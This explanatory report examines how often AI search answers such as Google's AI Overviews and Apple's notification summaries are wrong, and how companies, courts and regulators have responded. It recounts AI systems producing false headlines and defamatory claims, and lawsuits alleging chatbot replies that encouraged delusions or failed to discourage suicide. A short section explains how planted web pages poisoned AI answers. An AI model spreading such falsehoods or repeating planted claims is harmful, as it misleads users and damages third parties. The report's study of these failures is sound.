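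Surveys give little reason to think that users of opt-in assistants check answers more. In the Ipsos study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. People who used AI Mode every day were more likely to stop at the answer than people who used it about once a month (almost 40% compared with about a quarter). Chatbot users reported more clicking in the *Digital News Report 2026*, where 42% of those who used chatbots for news said they always or often went on to the original source. All these figures are self-reported, so they may be as inflated as the ones for overviews.

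### Asking for an acceptable error rate

The surveys on AI search answers covered trust, use and checking, but not how many wrong answers people would accept. Medical researchers have asked that question more directly. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a staff poll at a Copenhagen radiology department, held after new software for assessing knee X-rays misclassified its first patient. At a morning meeting in February 2022, the staff said how often radiologists and radiographers "may" make mistakes in reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often AI models may. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

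This was an informal poll of 44 people, and one unusual answer had a large effect. The researchers excluded a participant who would have accepted an error rate of 80% from AI and 30% from people. Including that person would make the averages about 8.4% for AI and 11.7% for people. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

The staff's 6.8% limit for AI errors was far below the error rates of both the software and people. In an earlier test, the software had been wrong 13% of the time, and human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases. Applied strictly, the limit would have ruled out the software and left the work to people who made about as many errors. The staff may not have known these rates, and they may have answered as much out of disappointment with the software as from careful judgment.

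Other patients and doctors have given similar answers. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women forgave a radiologist's missed cancer much more readily than one missed by AI, because they considered human error understandable but expected technology to work. Two of them pointed out that an AI system could repeat a mistake across many patients, while one radiologist might miss a few cases in a day. The same concern applies to an overview that gives everyone the same wrong answer.

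Overconfidence may also make a stated limit too strict. Most drivers think they drive better than average, so they might want a self-driving car to be safer than the average driver before they use it. Searchers who overrate their ability to find good pages might likewise set too strict a limit for overviews.

People can treat AI and humans almost alike when a survey asks them to weigh several features at once. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. The error rate and a second check mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision. They also hardly minded whether the checker was human. Asking about humans and AI one after the other, as the Copenhagen department did, may encourage people to give different answers for each.

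The error rate people will accept also depends on what a survey asks them to compare the AI with. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% wanted AI for disease screening to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of AI that helps a specialist with a diagnosis. The higher demand makes sense even though a specialist could catch the AI's mistakes, because the specialist is already a good fallback and an AI that is no better adds little. The formula for a tolerable error rate likewise gives a stricter limit when the fallback is good.

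Tolerance of chatbot errors varies with the kind of error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people read about chatbot mistakes and said whether they would use the chatbot again. They were more willing to do so after a factual error than after a hallucination or a biased answer. A hallucination may seem to reveal more about the system, even though a factual error can be just as harmful to someone who acts on it. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) compares tolerance in the two settings, on the reasoning that mistakes at work can lose people money or damage their reputation, while many private mistakes are easy to reverse.

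If a survey asked only what error rate is acceptable for AI search answers, people would have to guess how much harm an error does and what they would see without the answer. Two people who agree about the harm could still reply 10% and 5%, as in the earlier example, if only the second imagines a page of useful links. A survey could state these conditions, but its choice of comparison would still influence the result. In the Chinese study of ordinary search, a reader who trusted the first page with a clear answer got a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. People who knew that might accept a 9% error rate for overviews, but people comparing overviews with an encyclopedia probably would not.

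## Cases in which companies restricted or withdrew default answers

Google and Apple have each cut back an AI feature after its mistakes became public. What they removed gives some idea of which errors they would not tolerate.

### Google's launch errors in May 2024

Within days of the launch of AI Overviews in the United States, people were sharing screenshots of bad answers, including advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Google replied in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, on 30 May 2024, about a week after the screenshots began to spread.

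The post traces the rocks answer to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots, and hardly any serious pages discuss the question. The overview linked to the company's page. Google had designed overviews to show only information that top web results back up, and this one met that requirement.

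Google also said that many fake screenshots were circulating, including some that showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. The number of shocking screenshots was therefore a poor guide to how many shocking answers Google had shown.

By the time of the post, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and of advice from user-written pages such as forums, and it stopped showing overviews for some searches where they had not proved helpful. Outside measurements suggest that overviews became much rarer. BrightEdge, which sells search-optimisation software, found them on 27% of searches at launch and 11% in early June, according to Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results*. 9to5Google reported that the share was about 7% by late June, and that for education questions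 it had fallen from 26% to 13%.

BrightEdge chose its own set of searches, so its percentages do not describe all of Google's traffic, and Google may have had other reasons to show fewer overviews. If the figures are roughly right and accuracy stayed the same, the cut from 27% to 7% removed about three quarters of the wrong overviews and the same share of the right ones. Google evidently thought this trade-off worthwhile in June 2024, but in the browsing experiment of early 2026 it produced overviews for about 42% of searches.

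### What "one in seven million" measures

In the same blog post, Google reported fewer than one policy violation per seven million queries. It defines a violation as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. The definition does not list factual errors, and even the glue answer may not have counted, because Google describes it in the post only as "less-than-helpful advice".

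If 9% of overviews were wrong, as in Oumi's later test, seven million queries would produce 630,000 wrong answers for each violation.

To show by random sampling that a violation rate is below one in seven million, auditors would have to check about 21 million overviews and find no violations. People cannot have done that in two weeks, so Google must have found violations through automatic filters, reports from users and journalists, or both. The post mentions feedback and external reports just before it gives the figure. The count would therefore omit any harmful answer that no filter caught and nobody reported.

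Google's only claim about accuracy was that overviews were "on par" with featured snippets in its tests. The comparison is sensible because readers would often see a snippet if there were no overview, but the post gives no error rate for either feature and does not describe the tests. If overviews are only as accurate as snippets, they have to be better in some other way to be worth adding, for example by answering questions that no snippet covers.

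### Apple's false news headlines

When Apple launched notification summaries in October 2024, it gave the example of a busy group chat, where a summary can save someone from reading dozens of messages (Apple, 2024). But a news alert is already a summary, written by an editor to fit on a lock screen. Shortening it further saves a second or two at most and can easily change its meaning.

In December 2024, an alert with the BBC's logo, generated by Apple's AI notification summary feature, falsely told some iPhone users that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) described a similar case, in which the feature turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints*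 (2025) reports that other alerts under the BBC's name announced Luke Littler's victory in the world darts final before the match had been played and falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

The BBC complained to Apple in mid-December. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Press groups called this inadequate, and a *Washington Post* columnist then found a false summary of his own newspaper's reporting. Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in mid-January, about five weeks after the complaint.

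Apple kept notification summaries for apps outside news and entertainment and put them in italics. It also added a notice that a summary "may change the meaning of the original headlines", as quoted in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. Silicon Republic reported that Apple also began letting users turn off summaries for a particular app from the lock screen.

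According to 9to5Mac, Apple Intelligence was opt-in until the same update, iOS 18.3. MacStories' *iOS and iPadOS 18.3 Tweak Apple Intelligence and Add a Few Features* confirms that the final release turned it on by default. The false headlines had therefore reached only people who had opted in, and Apple withdrew the news summaries just before they would have reached many more.

The complaints are enough to explain Apple's decision. The decision looks like a stricter standard for a default feature, but Apple did not give that reason, and the other summaries still went out to the larger audience. A bad summary of a message from a relative in hospital can do more harm than a false darts result, but usually only one person sees it.

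The rule for showing an answer supports Apple's decision about news. In the earlier example, when the fallback was nearly as good as a correct answer, the highest acceptable error rate was only 1%. That limit is based only on harm to the reader. A false headline carrying the BBC's logo also harms the BBC, and including that harm would lower the limit further.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Under the formula, a limit of zero makes sense only if the summary is no more useful than the original alert. That may be true of a single headline, but probably not of a stack of 15. In practice the demand amounted to a permanent ban, since Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that companies had no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model would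 never make things up.

Apple brought news summaries back about eight months later, with iOS 26, as a category that users could choose during set-up. This respects users' wishes better than excluding news by default, but users who choose the summaries still do not know how often they are wrong.

### Health overviews in January 2026

*The Guardian* published an investigation of Google's AI Overviews on health topics at the start of 2026, and the OECD's AI incident database has an entry on the subject dated 2 January, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer against eating fatty food. Doctors usually recommend the reverse, and specialists warned that patients who followed the overview could be more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*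 (2026).

Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that the ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity. This omission is harmful because numbers that are right for one patient might falsely reassure another, who could then skip a follow-up appointment.

By 11 January, nine days after the OECD's entry, Google had removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo tried both and found no overview (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that Google had acted on particular phrases, not on health searches as a whole. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly different wordings could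 still bring up an overview. A Google spokesperson declined to discuss individual removals but said that the company acts when overviews lack context or fall short of its policies.

Google wrote in its 2024 post that it makes changes that improve many searches at once rather than simply fixing queries "one by one." The liver removals look very much like one-by-one fixes. Google may have made broader changes that outsiders couldn't see, but it did not withdraw overviews from medical questions in general. In an audit that September, 96.4% of realistic health questions still received them.

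Blocking answers to a specific search phrase protects only people who type that phrase. Someone reading her blood test results is more likely to search for one enzyme and her own result than for the phrase the newspaper used.

### A false identity in search results

In August 2026, American prosecutors charged a man from Oregon and an 18-year-old alleged accomplice with defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. The man allegedly posed on dating apps as a San Francisco 49ers player or a rich property investor and persuaded women to put money into fake investments. Hong (2026) reports in *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* that the National Football League and the team told the FBI he had never worked for them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon (2026) notes that both defendants are presumed innocent.

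Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to an FBI affidavit, search engines and AI "occasionally" identified him as a 49ers player. Investigators who searched for his name in January 2026 sometimes got the same false result. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he also shared a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team.

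The affidavit attributes the false results to his social media posts, in which he wore team clothing and claimed to be a player. He may have intended those posts only for the women he was meeting. The word "poisoned" in that headline suggests instead that he planted web pages to deceive the AI.

The affidavit blames search engines and AI together, so ordinary search was also at fault. But *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026) reports that a Google search for his name and the team's included a link to the official list of players among his own profiles. A reader could have opened the list and noticed that his name was missing. A system that looks for passages to support an answer can easily overlook such an absence, because the list doesn't state that he is not a player. Liu and colleagues suspected a similar cause for the poor results on questions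 whose correct answer was "no".

Nobody knows how much of the women's losses resulted from an AI answer. The alleged fraud began in 2022, before AI Overviews existed, and would probably have deceived many of them anyway. But a woman who checks a man's story has already begun to doubt him, and a false confirmation can defeat the only precaution she has taken.

People can also plant false answers deliberately. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater, and by the next day AI tools were repeating it, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, although Google describes this as a clarification of existing rules. The policy gives Google grounds to penalise a page once it has found it, but does little for people who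 search before then.

### A way back to the older Siri

Apple seems to have at least considered giving Siri AI users a way to leave it before anything went wrong. Internal versions of iOS 27 labelled the new Siri a "beta" and had a switch for leaving it, according to PhoneArena's *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* (2026), which cites Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. Internal versions often differ from the finished product, so this is better evidence of Apple's plans than of what iPhone owners can do now.

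Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and older phones keep the previous assistant, as Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* explains. Apple therefore has to maintain the older Siri anyway, so letting owners of newer phones return to it should take Apple little extra work. Someone who uses Siri only to set timers has almost nothing to gain from the new version.

Letting people switch off overviews can also raise the tolerable error rate for those who keep them. In an earlier example, 40% of searchers would have chosen overviews and 60% would not, and the limit was 2.6% when everybody saw them. The limit for the remaining users would rise to about 3.3% if half of the reluctant group switched overviews off, and to 5% if the whole group did. The benefit depends on people finding the switch, which is much more likely if it appears during set-up than if it is three menus deep.

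### Which errors companies act on

Google and Apple acted on errors that were easy to recognise or that somebody with influence had complained about.

| Feature | Who made the errors public | What the company did | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Users sharing screenshots | Limited satire and forum advice, showed fewer overviews | About a week |
| News summaries, 2024–25 | The BBC and other journalists | Suspended them for one category of app | About five weeks |
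| Liver-test overviews, 2026 | *The Guardian*, with specialists | Removed them for particular phrases | Up to nine days |

Neither company said what share of the answers had been wrong. The error about glue on pizza was obvious to anyone, and the BBC knew at once that it had not reported a suicide, but a newspaper had to bring in specialists to spot the problem with the liver ranges. Legal risk may also have begun to matter, since a German court has held Google liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

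Three cases are a small sample, and the press tends to cover only withdrawals that follow a public controversy. If a company quietly drops a feature because its own tests went badly, outsiders may never hear of it. Companies may therefore apply stricter standards in private than these cases suggest.

Public failures are poor evidence of how often a system is wrong. Suppose that one wrong summary in a million becomes a news story. A phone maker that shows 50 million summaries a day, of which 0.1% are wrong, would get a story about every 20 days. A small rival that shows 50,000 a day, of which 1% are wrong, would get one about every five and a half years. The rival's error rate is ten times higher, but its product would look much safer judged by news coverage. The chance of publicity also depends on the type of error. A false report of a suicide is far more likely to become a story than a wrong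 opening date for a museum.

An error limit that a company announced before release and then enforced would be much better evidence of what it tolerates. Neither Google, in its 2024 post, nor Apple, in its statement on the suspension, named an error rate that would lead it to withdraw a feature or bring one back. Google tested overviews on samples of typical searches before the launch, so it presumably had a measured error rate and may have had an internal limit. The makers of the rotavirus vaccines that followed RotaShield provide a model, since they ran trials large enough to detect the known danger before regulators licensed the vaccines.

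Such a test would have taken little work for news summaries, because a checker only needs to compare each summary with the short alert it came from. If the checker found no errors in about 3,000 summaries, Apple could be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than 0.1%. At a minute each, checking them would take one person just over six working days. Apple could have published the limit and the result, so that outsiders could judge whether the next false headline was one of the expected few or a sign that the test had missed something.

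## Court rulings and legal duties

The main laws that apply to AI search answers set no maximum error rate. European Union (EU) data-protection law requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate information about people. The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. But the makers choose the figure themselves, and ordinary search answers are not on the high-risk list.

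Courts look at individual answers rather than overall error rates. Google can be liable for one false statement about a company even if every other AI Overview that day was right. Even a thousand wrong opening dates for museums wouldn't normally give anyone grounds to sue.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publishing house. The AI Overview for that search began by answering yes, the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed features of the scam, such as tricking customers into paid subscriptions, and advised readers what to do. It also linked the publisher and one of its subsidiaries to unrelated companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning about other businesses, mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

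The publishers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

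The case turned on whether the overview was Google's own statement. Under a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine need not check the pages it lists, and has to act only when somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. LG München I declined to extend this protection to overviews for several reasons:

- The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and added recommendations.
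- Some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages, so the publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages over them.
- Only Google controls the AI and its algorithms.
- People need search engines to find their way around the web, but they do not need overviews, because the links already do that job.

The last reason resembles the role of the fallback in the formula for a tolerable error rate.

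Google argued that links show readers where the information comes from, and that people know they should not trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not usually excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges found that the overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. They added that the overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. In the browsing records, people hardly ever opened a cited source, which supports the court's view of readers.

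The court also said that Google "is certainly capable of verifying the content of the AI Overview" against its sources, according to the translation in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Such a check would have caught the invented connection with other companies, but it would not always be enough. For several damaging claims, Google cited complaints on review sites. The court held that reviews by unknown customers did not show that the claims were true, and that Google had to prove them because they could seriously harm the publishers' reputation.

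The publishers had to prove that a less damaging claim, that they worked with a particular debt-collection firm, was false. They offered no evidence, and the court refused to ban the claim. The ruling therefore requires more evidence for more harmful statements, much as aviation rules set stricter limits for more dangerous failures.

The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. The judges said Google might have to check only after a complaint. Google's later overviews no longer contained the false statements, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still granted the injunction because Google had given no binding promise and its algorithms might produce the statements again.

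Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). A higher court may therefore rule differently. A spokesperson told Xpert.Digital (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026) that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors", not how overviews work in general. Google also repeated its argument that people can verify the answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

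### A false answer in AI Mode

A second German case suggests that Google's liability does not depend on whether the reader asked for an AI answer, since the case concerned AI Mode, which people have to open. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who had left his post as a professor at a university hospital. In August 2026 a colleague told him what AI Mode produced when given his name and the German word for being released from one's duties. The answer said he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor.

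Google told the doctor it would take no action, and it still did not act after his lawyer sent a formal warning in September. The regional court in Aachen then issued an interim injunction barring the false answers. Forrester (2026) notes in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. He calls the mistake "entity conflation", in which a system attaches true facts to the wrong person or company. An auditor who checked only whether the facts appeared in the sources could miss this error.

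It makes sense that the reader's choice to use AI Mode did not protect Google. She may accept the risk of being misled, but she cannot consent on the doctor's behalf to the risk of a ruined reputation. Whether an AI feature is on by default or opt-in therefore matters much less for harm to third parties than for harm to readers.

### American defamation suits

The American case most like the Munich one concerns Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and says that none of the pages cited in Google's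 AI overview contained the claim.

Wolf River may have a stronger case than most because it does not appear to be a public figure and can point to specific losses, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later put its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, but no court has tested these figures. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline to move it to federal court. The judge did not address whether Google had defamed anyone.

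Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over its chatbots rather than its overviews. He lists 22 false statements made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a shooting. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and considers only whether he could possibly win, so the decision gives little indication of whether he will.

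Starbuck alleges that a Google AI tool generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly rely on the tool's output while claiming that it was habitually false. The judge let the figure stand for now because it was at least possible. Chatbots do not normally have access to records of how many users received an answer, so this number may well be made up too.

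Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy should defeat the claim. Adams postponed the question because the court did not yet know what the warnings said or who had seen them. Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case in which ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned its users about errors and the journalist had not believed the accusation.

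| Case | Product | How people reach it | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | AI Overviews | Shown by default | Interim injunction, appeal announced |
| Aachen doctor | AI Mode | Opened by the user | Interim injunction |
| Wolf River | AI Overviews | Shown by default | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck | Bard, Gemini and Gemma | Opened by the user | Motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 |
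| Walters | ChatGPT | Opened by the user | OpenAI won in May 2025 |

Default placement could still matter in American law because it may affect whether readers take a statement as fact. The Georgia court asked whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. A plaintiff has a weaker case when the reader opened a chatbot and saw its warnings than when a customer looked up a solar company and read an answer at the top of the page. Wolf River's case could test this, as could an Illinois suit over an overview that allegedly described a man as serving a life sentence for murder. A motion to dismiss the Illinois suit was pending in November 2025, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

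A high error rate does not by itself prove the fault that American defamation law requires. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make things up, but he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this output was probably false. If 9% of a system's answers are wrong, any given answer is still probably right. Private companies such as Wolf River generally need to show only negligence, and a measured error rate might count for more in their cases.

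A complaint changes a company's legal position because the company then knows about a particular false statement. Starbuck relies heavily on two letters that Google's lawyers received before the 22 statements appeared, and the Munich publishers and the Aachen doctor had also complained first. Defamation law therefore gives Google a good reason to handle complaints properly, but much less reason to reduce errors that nobody reports. It also protects only the people an answer is about, so a patient who skips an appointment after reading the wrong normal range for a liver test has no defamation claim.

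### Why product liability fits answers poorly

Product liability law could help that patient because an injured person usually does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product.

The *Krone* case of 2021 concerned an Austrian newspaper that recommended putting grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the error did not concern the paper as a physical object.

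An American appeals court reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* in 1991. Two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories.

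American courts have nevertheless treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, a chart for landing at Las Vegas showed two views that appeared to have the same scale, although one covered five times the distance of the other. An airliner crashed on the approach, and the court found the chart defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States*, the chart maker was liable even though the error came from the government procedure the chart depicted. The *Winter* court distinguished these decisions by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass.

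An AI Overview consists of sentences, like the mushroom guide in *Winter*, but many people use it more like a compass, reading off the result without checking. *Winter* protects Google if courts care mainly about form, but the chart cases become relevant if they care about how people use the overview. *Brocklesby* would be a particular problem for a search company, because accurately repeating a bad source would be no defence. The concern about discouraging authors seems weaker for text that no person wrote. Similarly, the Munich court gave little weight to free speech because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm rather than from a person's conviction.

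A plaintiff could also challenge the system's design instead of the answer's content. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an overview, that might mean withholding the answer and showing only the links. A court would then have to weigh much the same factors as those in the formula for a tolerable error rate.

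The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use free of charge. However, its preamble says that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The directive does not settle whether dangerous advice in a generated answer is a defect in the AI system or information of the kind in *Krone*.

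Even on the broader reading, the directive would cover only some of the harm that wrong answers cause. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or a damaged reputation. The horseradish reader might have a claim if an AI system had given her the advice, but the Munich publishers and the women who trusted the false football player would not. The directive does make claims easier to prove, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or its link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so this test also sets no numerical error rate.

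### Duties that grow with the number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing under these rules in April 2023. Google and Microsoft must therefore assess "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also take reasonable and effective measures against the risks and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

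These duties are about managing risk, not accuracy as such. A few false answers about where to vote might create a systemic risk, even though many wrong answers about films might not. The Commission regards AI errors as relevant, and in March 2024 it asked Google and Microsoft, among others, how they were dealing with risks from generative AI, including "hallucinations".

The act fits the earlier argument that large services should check more but need not meet a lower error limit. Its threshold of 45 million users applies whether or not people chose the product. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to September 2025. The extra duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, but being opt-in would not exempt ChatGPT.

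### Competition measures on AI answers and defaults

Competition authorities have examined AI Overviews closely, mostly on behalf of publishers and rival companies. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, which allows the authority to impose special rules on the company. In January 2026 the authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of these features, as it has done since July, and to attribute the content it uses properly. Better attribution could help readers check answers, but the proposal does not require answers to be accurate.

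The authority also proposed screens on Android phones and in Chrome that ask people which search engine they want. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires similar choices and makes Google let people change default settings easily. The Act normally applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and belong to a large enough company. These rules address default placement more directly than any others, but the default they cover is the choice of search engine. Google comes with AI Overviews, and people who switch to Bing may get AI answers there too.

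In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode on unfair terms, a dispute about payment and control. American publishers have brought similar complaints with less success. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that a federal judge ruled for Google in suits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*. Both companies had objected to the effect of overviews on their businesses, and a publisher can lose as many visitors to a correct overview as to a wrong one.

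Competition law could still apply to a false answer in some circumstances. In September 2025 a German doctors' association asked a court in Frankfurt to ban an overview about penis-lengthening surgery, arguing that Google was abusing its dominance. The court accepted that false information in an overview could unfairly hinder a business that depends on search. It rejected the request because it did not consider the overview wrong when read as a whole.

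### Claims about how safe a product is

Companies can also be liable for what they say about their products, whether or not people choose to use them. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints mention dangerous medical advice and responses that encouraged delusions or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. The courts have not decided whether the allegations are true, but the states sued even though people have to open ChatGPT themselves.

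Google could face the same kind of claim over AI Overviews if it promised more than it delivered. But its public statements are hard to test because they name no error rate. If Google published an error limit for health questions and missed it, a state would have a much clearer case. Consumer law may therefore discourage companies from publishing the error limits readers most need, unless a regulator requires all of them to.
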